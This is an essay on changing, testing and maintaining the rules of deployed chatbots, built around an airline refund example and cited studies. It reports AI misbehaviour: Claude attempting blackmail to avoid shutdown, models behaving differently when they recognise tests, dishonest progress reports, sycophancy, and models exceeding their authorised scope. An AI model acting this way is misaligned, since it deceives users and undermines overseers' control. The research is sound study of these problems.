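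The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent side effects. The Llama model fulfilled 11.9% of harmful requests on one test, up from 8.2%, and about 6.5% on another, down from 8.5%. The largest model stayed at 48% on the first test but rose from 42% to 59% on the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

Subtracting the vector from the original models while they ran reduced both traits to below 6%. The answers stayed coherent, except that Llama's coherence score fell to 40% with the vector for made-up facts. These results aren't directly comparable with preventative steering, because the original models showed the traits much less to begin with.

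Whether a trait responds to steering depends on the model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted vectors for up to 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly and adding the vector raised its score by no more than 10 points out of 100. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Exaggeration, making things up and sycophancy responded most to steering. Of 19 general traits, 16 could be amplified in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b.

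For the airline, the natural traits matter most, because a chatbot that promises refunds may be too eager to help by default. The study doesn't show that such a trait is hard to turn down, because Zeng and colleagues pushed traits upwards, and a trait that starts at 92 can't gain more than 8 points. They also steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of the 19 general traits. In some pairs of amplifiable traits, the two traits weakened each other so much that both were lost. This never happened in pairs that included a natural trait. So a developer can't assume that two vectors that work separately will work together. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more useful for examining a model than for controlling it.

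### Changing what a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the most detailed study so far of the effects of changing a model's internal concepts one at a time. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later in the text.

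To find the directions, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at each layer affects the final layer. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying the activations by J, and then by the weights that normally turn the final layer into token scores, gives a ranked list of words. The averaging separates words the model is generally ready to produce from those it is about to produce in one particular sentence.

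Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

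A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

The interventions affected some kinds of task but not others. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internals. When asked to name the language, it answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

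Removing the ten strongest of these directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly changed performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging the sentiment of a text.

Earlier editing and steering research had shown little selectivity of this kind, but a per-case rule needs a different kind. The France swap is useful evidence because it affects every question about France, whereas the airline wants to change answers about used tickets without affecting answers about cancelled flights. In the Spanish passage, a change that altered the model's answer about the language did not alter the language it wrote in. So if a developer changed a concept and then asked the chatbot about its refund policy, a correct answer would not show that it had stopped making promises.

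Changing one concept in a model can expose a quite different behaviour. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 learned in a fictional scenario that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model usually remarked in its reasoning that this looked like a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the model's internal directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario". Remarks about testing fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs. It still declined in the large majority of runs, often on ethical grounds, but its belief that the situation was artificial had been preventing some of the blackmail.

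Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to explain why a form of training made Haiku 4.5 more honest. They interrupted the model partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles suited to the situation, but never trained its behaviour in the tasks themselves. On a test in which an agent had planted a fake software bug and then had to report its progress, the dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second honesty test, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the gain, so the training also worked through something the researchers had not identified.

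### Reading, changing and guaranteeing

Optimists and sceptics about this research often disagree because they want different things from it, such as reading an internal state, changing it or guaranteeing a behaviour. These goals require very different amounts of knowledge.

The case for progress is strongest for reading a model's internals. The Jacobian lens needs one extra matrix multiplication per layer and gives its results in words. In a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on arithmetic questions, and neither appeared in a comparison model. An auditor who knew nothing about the objective would have had to pick out those two words from the rest, but that is much easier than inspecting billions of weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small lens example on an open model, so the method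 doesn't depend on access to Claude. Reading activations already has a practical use, since Anthropic's least compute-intensive classifier system starts with a probe.

Changing a model's internal state works often enough to be useful to researchers. If replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes its answer from 8 legs to 6, that is good evidence that the model used the concept to reach its answer. A 70% success rate is impressive for that purpose but too low for enforcing a refund policy. After several years of work on steering, a plain instruction still beat every internal method in *AxBench*.

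A guarantee would have to cover every message a customer might write, so a developer would need to know every way the model can come to promise a refund. The July study gives reason to doubt that today's tools can find them all. The model can do some well-practised tasks without using the directions the lens can read. The lens also misses many ideas that have no single-word name, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its readouts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring these directions would be enough to detect every dangerous plan.

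This study makes Amodei's hope for reliable diagnostic tools within five to ten years look more reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of its findings and still doubt that such tools will arrive before they are needed. Neither forecast solves the airline's current problem, but if the airline runs an open model, it could train a probe on past conversations to flag replies that are turning into refund promises, and then have ordinary code check the booking. The probe would sometimes miss a promise, but it would not change the answers about baggage.

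## Testing whether a fix works and what else it changed

Suppose the airline has rewritten a sentence in its prompt or trained its model on new examples. Before releasing the new version to every customer, the staff need to know whether the chatbot still promises refunds after travel and whether any of its other answers have got worse. Finding side effects takes far more work than checking the fix, because the change could have affected almost anything the chatbot writes, usually only slightly.

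### Building the test

The staff first reproduce the fault in the old version. They take late refund requests from the chat logs, with the conversation that led up to each one, and run them again. If the old version promised refunds in 20% of its replies to real customers but in none of its test replies, the test lacks something that causes the fault, perhaps the customers' earlier messages. A clean result for the new version would then not show that the fix works.

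The test also has to use the settings that customers get, including reasoning effort, which is how much the model reasons before it answers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for one model on prompts that tend to induce errors. The model made errors on 16.7% of them at low effort and 4.3% at maximum effort. An airline that tested at maximum effort but served customers at low effort could underestimate its error rate by a factor of about four.

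The test cases should include requests that the rule covers and similar ones that it does not.

| Customer's request | Correct reply | What a wrong reply suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Has flown out and wants money back for the return | Explains that no refund is due | The fix does not work |
| The same, worded as "What happens to the rest of my ticket?" | Explains that no refund is due | The fix depends on the wording |
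| Has flown out, but the airline cancelled the return | Confirms the refund | The fix is too broad |
| Has flown out and wants a different seat on the return | Changes the seat | The fix affects other requests about used tickets |

None of these cases should appear in the training examples or the prompt, or the test will partly measure memory. Each case also needs several runs, because the same message can get different replies. A fault that occurs in 20% of replies to a message has a 33% chance of not appearing in five runs (0.8⁵).

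The old and new versions then answer the same cases, and someone scores every reply without knowing which version wrote it. If a classifier does the scoring, its mistakes affect the measured failure rate. If 1% of replies are bad, a classifier that finds all of them but also flags 0.5% of the acceptable ones gives a measured rate of about 1.5%.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the new version makes no refund promise in 3,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

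p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million relevant conversations. As a rule of thumb, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so lowering that limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials have to be independent, which rules out counting repeated runs of the same message as separate trials. If the staff collect 3,000 replies by running 300 messages ten times each, and each message tends to get either ten good replies or ten bad ones, they learn little more than they would from 300 trials, and the limit is closer to 1%. Once every message has had a few runs, adding messages is more useful than adding runs.

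Comparing two versions takes a different calculation. To detect a change in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

trials. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of noticing a change of this size if there is one. Suppose the old chatbot wrongly refuses 1% of the refunds that are due and the new one refuses 1.5%. Then

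n = 7.84 × 0.0247 / 0.000025 ≈ 7,700.

With about 7,700 trials per version, the staff would expect about 77 wrong refusals from the old chatbot and 116 from the new one. With 300 trials per version, they would expect 3 and 4.5, a difference too small to tell the versions apart.

To detect a fall in refund promises from 20% to 0.5%, the staff need about 35 trials per version by the same formula, which is only a rough guide when failures are so few. They can therefore confirm in an afternoon that the fix works and still know almost nothing about its side effects.

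Running many checks also produces false alarms. If the airline tests each of its 80 rules at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect about four "significant" differences, and the chance of at least one is 98% if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% threshold by 80 would reduce the false alarms, but detecting the rise from 1% to 1.5% would then take about 18,000 trials per version. Retesting only the rules that showed a difference, using new cases, takes fewer trials.

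### Why test prompts may not represent real use

These calculations apply only to conversations like the ones in the test. Suppose the new version fails on 0.1% of plainly worded requests and on 3% of those from customers who have already argued with the airline by phone. If nine tenths of the test cases are plainly worded, the measured failure rate is 0.39%. If only half of real requests are plainly worded, the true rate is 1.55%. Running more trials with the same mixture would make the 0.39% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

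Taking the test cases from chat logs makes them more realistic, but the customers in those logs were replying to the old chatbot. When it promised them a refund, they thanked it and left. A chatbot that explains that no refund is due will get more follow-up messages from people who disagree, and the logs contain few examples of those. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggested.

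The airline should therefore give the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of customers first. A small release is good for finding large faults and ones nobody thought to test for, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. If the airline gets 2,000 late refund requests a week and 5% of customers have the new version, it will see 100 relevant conversations a week and need 30 weeks to reach 3,000.

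The airline also needs to be able to return to the old version. Its staff should keep the old prompt, weights and classifier thresholds together, since they worked as a set, and decide beforehand which results would make them switch back. Switching back stops new mistakes, but the airline may still have to honour promises the new version has already made.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these safeguards when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but still released a model that flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the fullest account.

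The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

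Two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the frank answer wins by 0.84 to 0.74. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.68. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight to approval would therefore pass when tested separately, and the fault would appear only when they were tested together.

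When OpenAI tested the combined model, the offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the experts who spend time talking to each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. It launched the model because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

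A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test OpenAI ran measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to earn that kind of approval. More users would only have made OpenAI surer that people liked the answers.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the prompt change helped.

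OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it also changed its criteria for a release. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress. Under the new criteria, OpenAI could block a launch over deception, made-up facts, unreliability or personality, relying on indirect measurements or testers' judgement even if the A/B results were good. It also promised sycophancy tests, a trial phase for volunteers, and announcements of even subtle updates.

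Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is fair in this case, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, so it is hard to know how many good releases would be delayed if testers had a veto. A veto also doesn't help if nobody notices the fault, as happened half a year later when GPT-5.1 reached users with its talk of goblins.

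### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successors

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. The model was due for release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it behaved more deceptively in testing than its predecessor had. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

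This was a regression because these behaviours had recently improved. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The new model did improve on a different fault, "laziness", in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. The airline could face the same choice. A chatbot trained to finish more requests may pay more refunds without asking anyone, and the share of completed requests would rise whether or not it did so.

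OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in 2025, whereas in 2026 it measured the behaviour that went wrong and acted on the result. The decision fits the criteria OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, but those criteria may not fully explain it, because OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face and the company was under heavy public scrutiny. Press reports of the decision give no failure rates, and outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or what standard it had to meet.

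OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Help Net Security reported that in October OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, which it described as more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what it could not do. Doing better than an older model doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Terra met the standard that Astra failed to meet.

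GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the model is more efficient at difficult tasks and produces documents and spreadsheets that follow the user's directions more closely. The article gives no results for the two faults that had held back the model's predecessor, so it is not evidence that OpenAI corrected them.

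### Checking that earlier decisions survive

When the rules are code, a developer can replay old cases exactly and see which decisions a new rule would change. Two research systems from 2026 include this replay in their procedure for adding rules. In both, a language model proposes the rules, and ordinary software decides whether to accept them.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an agent may carry out an action. A language model turns the proposed action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of action, the recipient and the authorisation. Each rule then tests some of these fields and allows or refuses the action.

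Suppose one of the airline's rules refuses a refund if the customer has flown any leg, and a new rule allows a refund if the airline cancelled a leg. A passenger who flew to Lisbon and whose flight home was cancelled meets both conditions. VEPA's checking program would reject the pair of rules and return this case as an example of the conflict. The language model could then propose limiting the older rule to tickets with no cancelled leg.

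VEPA can still select a proposal that loses an earlier correct decision. It scores each valid set of rules separately on repairing known failures and on preserving earlier correct decisions, then selects the set whose lower score is highest. A set that scores 0.90 on repairs and 0.85 on earlier decisions therefore beats one that scores 0.70 and 0.99.

In a test on a mixture of three safety benchmarks, VEPA's updates made 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for four other methods. VEPA also had the highest F1 score, 0.86 against 0.80 for the runner-up. But an error rate of 3.8% would still mean 380 new mistakes in 10,000 previously correct decisions. The airline could protect its most important cases by rejecting any update that changes the decision in any of them.

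A new rule in VEPA takes effect only after 13 supporting cases if no case contradicts it, or about 32 if one does. By the calculation used earlier for refund promises, 13 cases without a contradiction exclude only error rates above about 21% at 95% confidence, and excluding rates above 5% takes 59. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a lenient threshold so that the system could learn from little feedback. They also note that the language model may have derived the rule from some of the same cases that count as support, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

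VEPA's guarantees start only after the language model has filled in the record, so a mistake in filling it in can still lead to a wrong decision. The system also can't learn a rule about anything the record has no field for. If the airline's record doesn't show who cancelled a flight, the system can't learn the exception for cancelled flights, however much feedback it gets.

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) applies a similar idea to rules that find names, dates and case numbers in court decisions. The language model writes a repair using some of the labelled examples, and the software tests the repair on others. The software keeps the repair only if the F1 score on those examples does not fall or if precision, the share of matches that are correct, improves.

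Because of the "or", a repair can meet the condition even if it makes the rules miss more dates. Suppose the rules find 90 of 100 dates with 10 false matches before a repair, and 70 with 2 false matches after it. Precision rises from 90% to 97%, which meets the condition, but the rules lose 20 correct matches.

Even so, the check helped. For dates, quantities and codes, the language model's first attempt scored 74.2. Repairs without the check lowered the score to 63.2, because they fitted the failures the model had been shown and did worse on new text. With the check, repairs raised the score to 83.5.

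Kovács and colleagues also tried correcting three rules by hand, with one sentence of feedback for each. The score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6, and the other two scores rose by 3.4 and 0.6 points. The score for demographic details such as nationality, which had received no feedback, fell by 2.7 points. Scores varied by about 3 points between repeated runs, so this loss and the 0.6-point gain may be due to chance.

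Replaying every old case takes little compute for code but a lot for written instructions, because a language model has to answer each one again. *SYNAPSE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects which tests to rerun after someone edits one instruction. It includes the tests in which the agent reported using that instruction and those in which it used closely related ones.

In one of their examples, an instruction to leave out units made an agent answer "41,809.82" when the document said "41,809.82 crores" (a crore is ten million). Rewriting the instruction fixed this kind of error, but a correct answer about a receipt gained a comma and became wrong. The agent had reported using only a neighbouring instruction for the receipt, so rerunning only the cases where it reported using the edited instruction would have missed the change. The comma may be random variation, and the agent's report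 may be inaccurate. Still, the method suggests a sensible order for the airline's tests. After editing its rule on used tickets, the airline could rerun the tests on cancellations and vouchers immediately and leave those on pets for a later full run.

### When repairing the faulty part makes things worse

Many chatbots pass a request through several components. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) found that repairing the faulty component can make the chatbot perform worse. Their customer-service agent had four components, each a separate call to a language model. The first rewrote the customer's request, the second planned the steps, the third (the router) chose which function to call, and the fourth wrote the reply.

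To find the main source of failures, they replaced one component's output at a time with a correct one from a stronger model and reran the rest. Correcting the router helped most. They then tried a realistic repair, adding five examples of past mistakes and their corrections to one component's prompt. The table shows the effect on a failure score, where lower is better.

| Model | Examples added to the router | Examples added to the request rewriter |
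|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

With two of the three models, repairing the router made the agent worse. With GPT-4o mini, rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a better model made almost no difference. Replacing the router's output with the correct one, however, lowered GPT-4o mini's failure score by about 2 points, so the researchers had correctly diagnosed the router as a source of failure, but their repairs didn't fix it.

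Yoon and Kim suggest that later components adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones, and that repairing an earlier component disrupts this adaptation. Something similar could easily happen at the airline. Suppose its router often labels baggage claims as refunds, so a developer has set the component that writes replies to treat any "refund" that mentions a suitcase as a baggage claim. Once the router labels requests correctly, that component will treat a real refund request as a baggage claim if the customer mentions her suitcase.

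The experiment supports this explanation only weakly. The measure of adaptation was high for the two models that got worse and zero for the third, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. The five examples were severe mistakes in choosing a function, and may simply have pushed the router towards the functions named in them. The examples used for Qwen came from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. The improvement from repairing the request rewriter was not statistically significant by itself after correction for multiple comparisons, although the difference between the two repairs was significant for GPT-4o mini and Qwen. All the repairs were in one simulated shop, and the test covered only the agent's first action.

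Whatever the explanation, if the airline improves its router, it should test the whole chatbot again and count wrong promises and wrong payments, because a router that chooses the right function more often can still leave customers with worse answers.

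## Maintaining and removing rules as the model changes

A rule keeps using the airline's resources after it has passed its tests. If the rule is in the system prompt, the model processes it with every request. Staff have to compare it with each new rule on the same subject, keep its test current, and review it whenever the supplier replaces the model. Somebody also has to remember why the rule exists, or nobody will dare to delete it.

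### What a rule costs to run

The token cost is the easiest to calculate. Breunig put Claude 4's system prompt at about 23,000 tokens, so a million requests with a prompt of that length would use about 23 billion input tokens on the prompt alone. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens as of November 2026, and at that price those tokens would cost about $92,000.

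Prompt caching greatly reduces this. The supplier stores the results of processing a text and reuses them for later requests that begin with the same text. On most Claude models a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, and on several newer ones even less.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | 23 billion tokens, no caching | The same tokens, all from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $184,000 | $4,600 |
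| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $92,000 | $4,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $46,000 | $2,300 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $2,300 | $230 |

Storing the prompt for five minutes on Opus 5.5 costs $5 per million tokens, or about 12 cents for this prompt. If the million requests were spread over 30 days and the software had to store a new copy every five minutes, the 8,640 copies would add about $1,000 to the $4,600.

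A single rule is therefore cheap to run. The airline's revised refund rule is about 110 tokens long, so adding it to a million requests on Opus 5.5 costs $440 without caching and $22 with it.

Caching also reduces the savings from sending the model only the rules that apply to a message. The selected text differs between requests, so the supplier can't reuse it. If each of the airline's 80 rules is 100 tokens long, sending all of them from the cache costs $0.0016 per request on Opus 5.5, while sending five at full price costs $0.0020. Selection may still be worthwhile because the model makes fewer mistakes with fewer rules.

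The larger expense is staff time. Detecting a rise in wrong refusals from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700 trials per version. With 8,000 tokens of rules in each trial, the prompts for one version cost about $250 without caching, or half that with Anthropic's discount for non-urgent work. An employee who scores one reply a minute needs 128 hours to score the replies for one version.

### When the supplier retires a model

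A developer can keep using an old software library for years, but requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI promises at least six months for most of its models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, reports that the cycle of retirement and replacement repeats about every 12 months.

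In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the model had been shut down. People who read a sample of the late changes classed 40% as repairs to a live service and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, so a late change does not always mean the application broke. Many public projects are small, and an airline would probably be more careful. Longer notice seems to help, since 13% of changes came late when OpenAI gave a year's warning, compared with 89% when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days.

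Few developers seem to have reviewed their rules when they changed models. They modified a prompt in only 8% of the changes and mentioned an evaluation or regression tests in 4.5%. Some developers may have tested without mentioning it, but most changes involved little more than replacing the model's name.

A correction in the weights is harder to carry over to a new model than one in the prompt. Applications that used only prompts needed a median of 6 added lines of code to switch models, while the 62 fine-tuned ones needed 693, because a fine-tuned version becomes useless when its base model is retired. If the airline trains its refund rule into a rented model, it should keep the training examples, since it will need them to train the next one.

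Changing only the model name is risky even if the new model is better on average. Suppose the old model handles 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one handles 930. The new model may have fixed 70 cases but failed 40 that the old one handled correctly, so the customers in those 40 now get worse answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) looked for such losses in six model families used to judge search results. It found substantial turnover in every family and concluded that developers cannot treat a new version as a drop-in replacement. In nearly every family, a prompt with a detailed rubric led to many more losses than a simpler prompt. Judging search results is a different task from answering customers, but the finding is a reason to retest long, detailed prompts first.

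### The life of a hot fix

The system prompt for Claude 3.7 contained several short instructions for known weaknesses, including the procedure for counting letters and a warning against hackneyed imagery in poems. Breunig found that all of these were missing from Claude 4's prompt. When he asked the new model how many Rs are in "strawberry", it answered correctly without the instruction. The new prompt also contained new hot fixes, such as the ban on opening with flattery.

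Breunig infers that Anthropic had trained the new model to avoid the old faults, so the prompt no longer needed to mention them. This is likely, since a company has good reason to train away a fault it has written a rule for. But the strawberry question was famous by then, and a model could have learned the answer without getting better at counting. The new model might also have improved for reasons unrelated to the old rules. Asking both models to count letters in a few hundred unusual words, with and without the instruction, would show whether the rule had become unnecessary.

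*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, a developer's comparison of the system prompts in two versions of Anthropic's coding tool, found a similar pattern in September 2025. The prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, and several strict orders became milder. For example, a requirement to answer in fewer than four lines became a remark that concise answers are generally that short. Meanwhile, a single line about Git, the program that records versions of code, grew into a list of forbidden commands, most of which could destroy work. The comparison suggests that training had made the deleted rules unnecessary and that real incidents had prompted the new ones, but both explanations are guesses based on the prompt's text.

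A company may also have dropped fewer rules than the deleted lines suggest. For example, the rule that Claude must never commit changes (record them permanently) unless asked was missing from the tool's general instructions but reappeared in the Git section.

The airline's hot fixes may last longer than Anthropic's, because the airline cannot train the next model. It has to wait for a new version that happens to lack the fault, and the supplier may not know about the fault. Prompts also tend to grow, because there is little pressure to delete a rule that costs $22 per million requests, and an employee who deletes one too early may cause a visible mistake.

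### When an old rule does harm

An instruction that corrected one model can make the next one worse. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills, which are files of instructions a model loads for a particular kind of task, are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 if they were written for earlier models, and can lower the quality of its work. Breunig reports that a reviewer, Mike Taylor, got terrible results when he used his existing skill for making presentations with Fable, and much better results after he deleted a good part of the instructions.

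Breunig's explanation is that newer models follow instructions more closely. Suppose an older model looked up the airline's fare rules in only 60% of the cases that needed it, so a developer wrote "CRITICAL: ALWAYS check the fare rules before answering" and raised the figure to 95%. A newer model might reach 95% without the instruction. With it, the model also looks up the fare rules when a customer asks about wifi. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes this problem in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which may use a tool too often if the prompt contains emphatic wording that earlier models needed. It also advises removing long instructions against formatting for Fable 5.1, because that model already formats less and, with those instructions, could leave out structure that the reader needs.

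Closer instruction following can also mean that a new model needs more rules. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Tursio, a product that turns questions into database searches. Its prompts passed all their tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 often failed to sort results by date when a user asked about a change "over time", because the prompts did not include that rule. In its guide to GPT-4.1, OpenAI warned that the model followed instructions more closely and inferred unstated rules less readily. After the company rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

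The starting score of 100% makes the old model look somewhat better than it was. Developers had adjusted the prompts until that model passed, so any other model could only match it or do worse. The same applies to the rewritten prompts. The company built a separate set of 110 questions for future changes because its existing tests covered only current use. An airline that tries a new model with a prompt adjusted for the old one may likewise underestimate the new model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* calls this the coupling of model and prompt.

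A change in the software around a model can alter a rule's effect, even if the model responds to the rule as it did before. Suppose the airline's prompt tells the chatbot to set out its reasoning in every refund decision. With Fable 5, a request to reproduce internal reasoning can trigger one of Anthropic's classifiers, which refuses the request. If the airline has set up Anthropic's fallback, Opus 4.8 then answers instead, so a previously harmless rule could give some customers a weaker model.

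Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Conflicting instructions were one reason. In a single request, the system prompt, the skills and the user might tell Claude both to leave suitable documentation and to add no comments, and Claude had to work out which to follow.

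Anthropic kept some of that text by moving the instructions for code review and verification into skills that Claude loads when it needs them. The evaluations may have missed some of the harm from the removal. Anthropic writes that it originally added strict rules to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. An event that happens once in 10,000 sessions would hardly affect a coding score, so the result is good evidence about ordinary work but not about rare accidents.

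### Grok's prompt failures in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, two changes to its instructions caused public scandals. The second change brought back instructions that xAI had already retired.

Somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 am on 14 May, according to a statement reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the chatbot began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have a team watch for bad answers around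 the clock. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

The second failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July with an update to code that supplied Grok's instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update unexpectedly brought back instructions the company no longer intended to use. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted the country's president, and Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission, according to Maginative (2025).

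To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It identified three lines: a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the response, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

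Two of the three lines look harmless, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. An instruction to match the tone of a post works well when the post is friendly, but its effect depends on what users write, so testing it only on polite posts would not have revealed a problem.

Removing lines one at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two lines is enough to produce the behaviour, deleting just one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. Testing every combination of three lines takes eight tests, but 80 rules have 2⁸⁰ combinations, far too many to try. xAI mentions several ablations and experiments but gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

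Musk placed the main difficulty in the foundation model, the underlying model that xAI trains before adding a prompt. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's political extremes with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". His remark and xAI's explanation are compatible. An ablation shows how a line affects one particular model, and a model with different training might have matched a user's tone without praising Hitler. Removing the lines stopped them from triggering the behaviour, but the model could still produce it in other circumstances.

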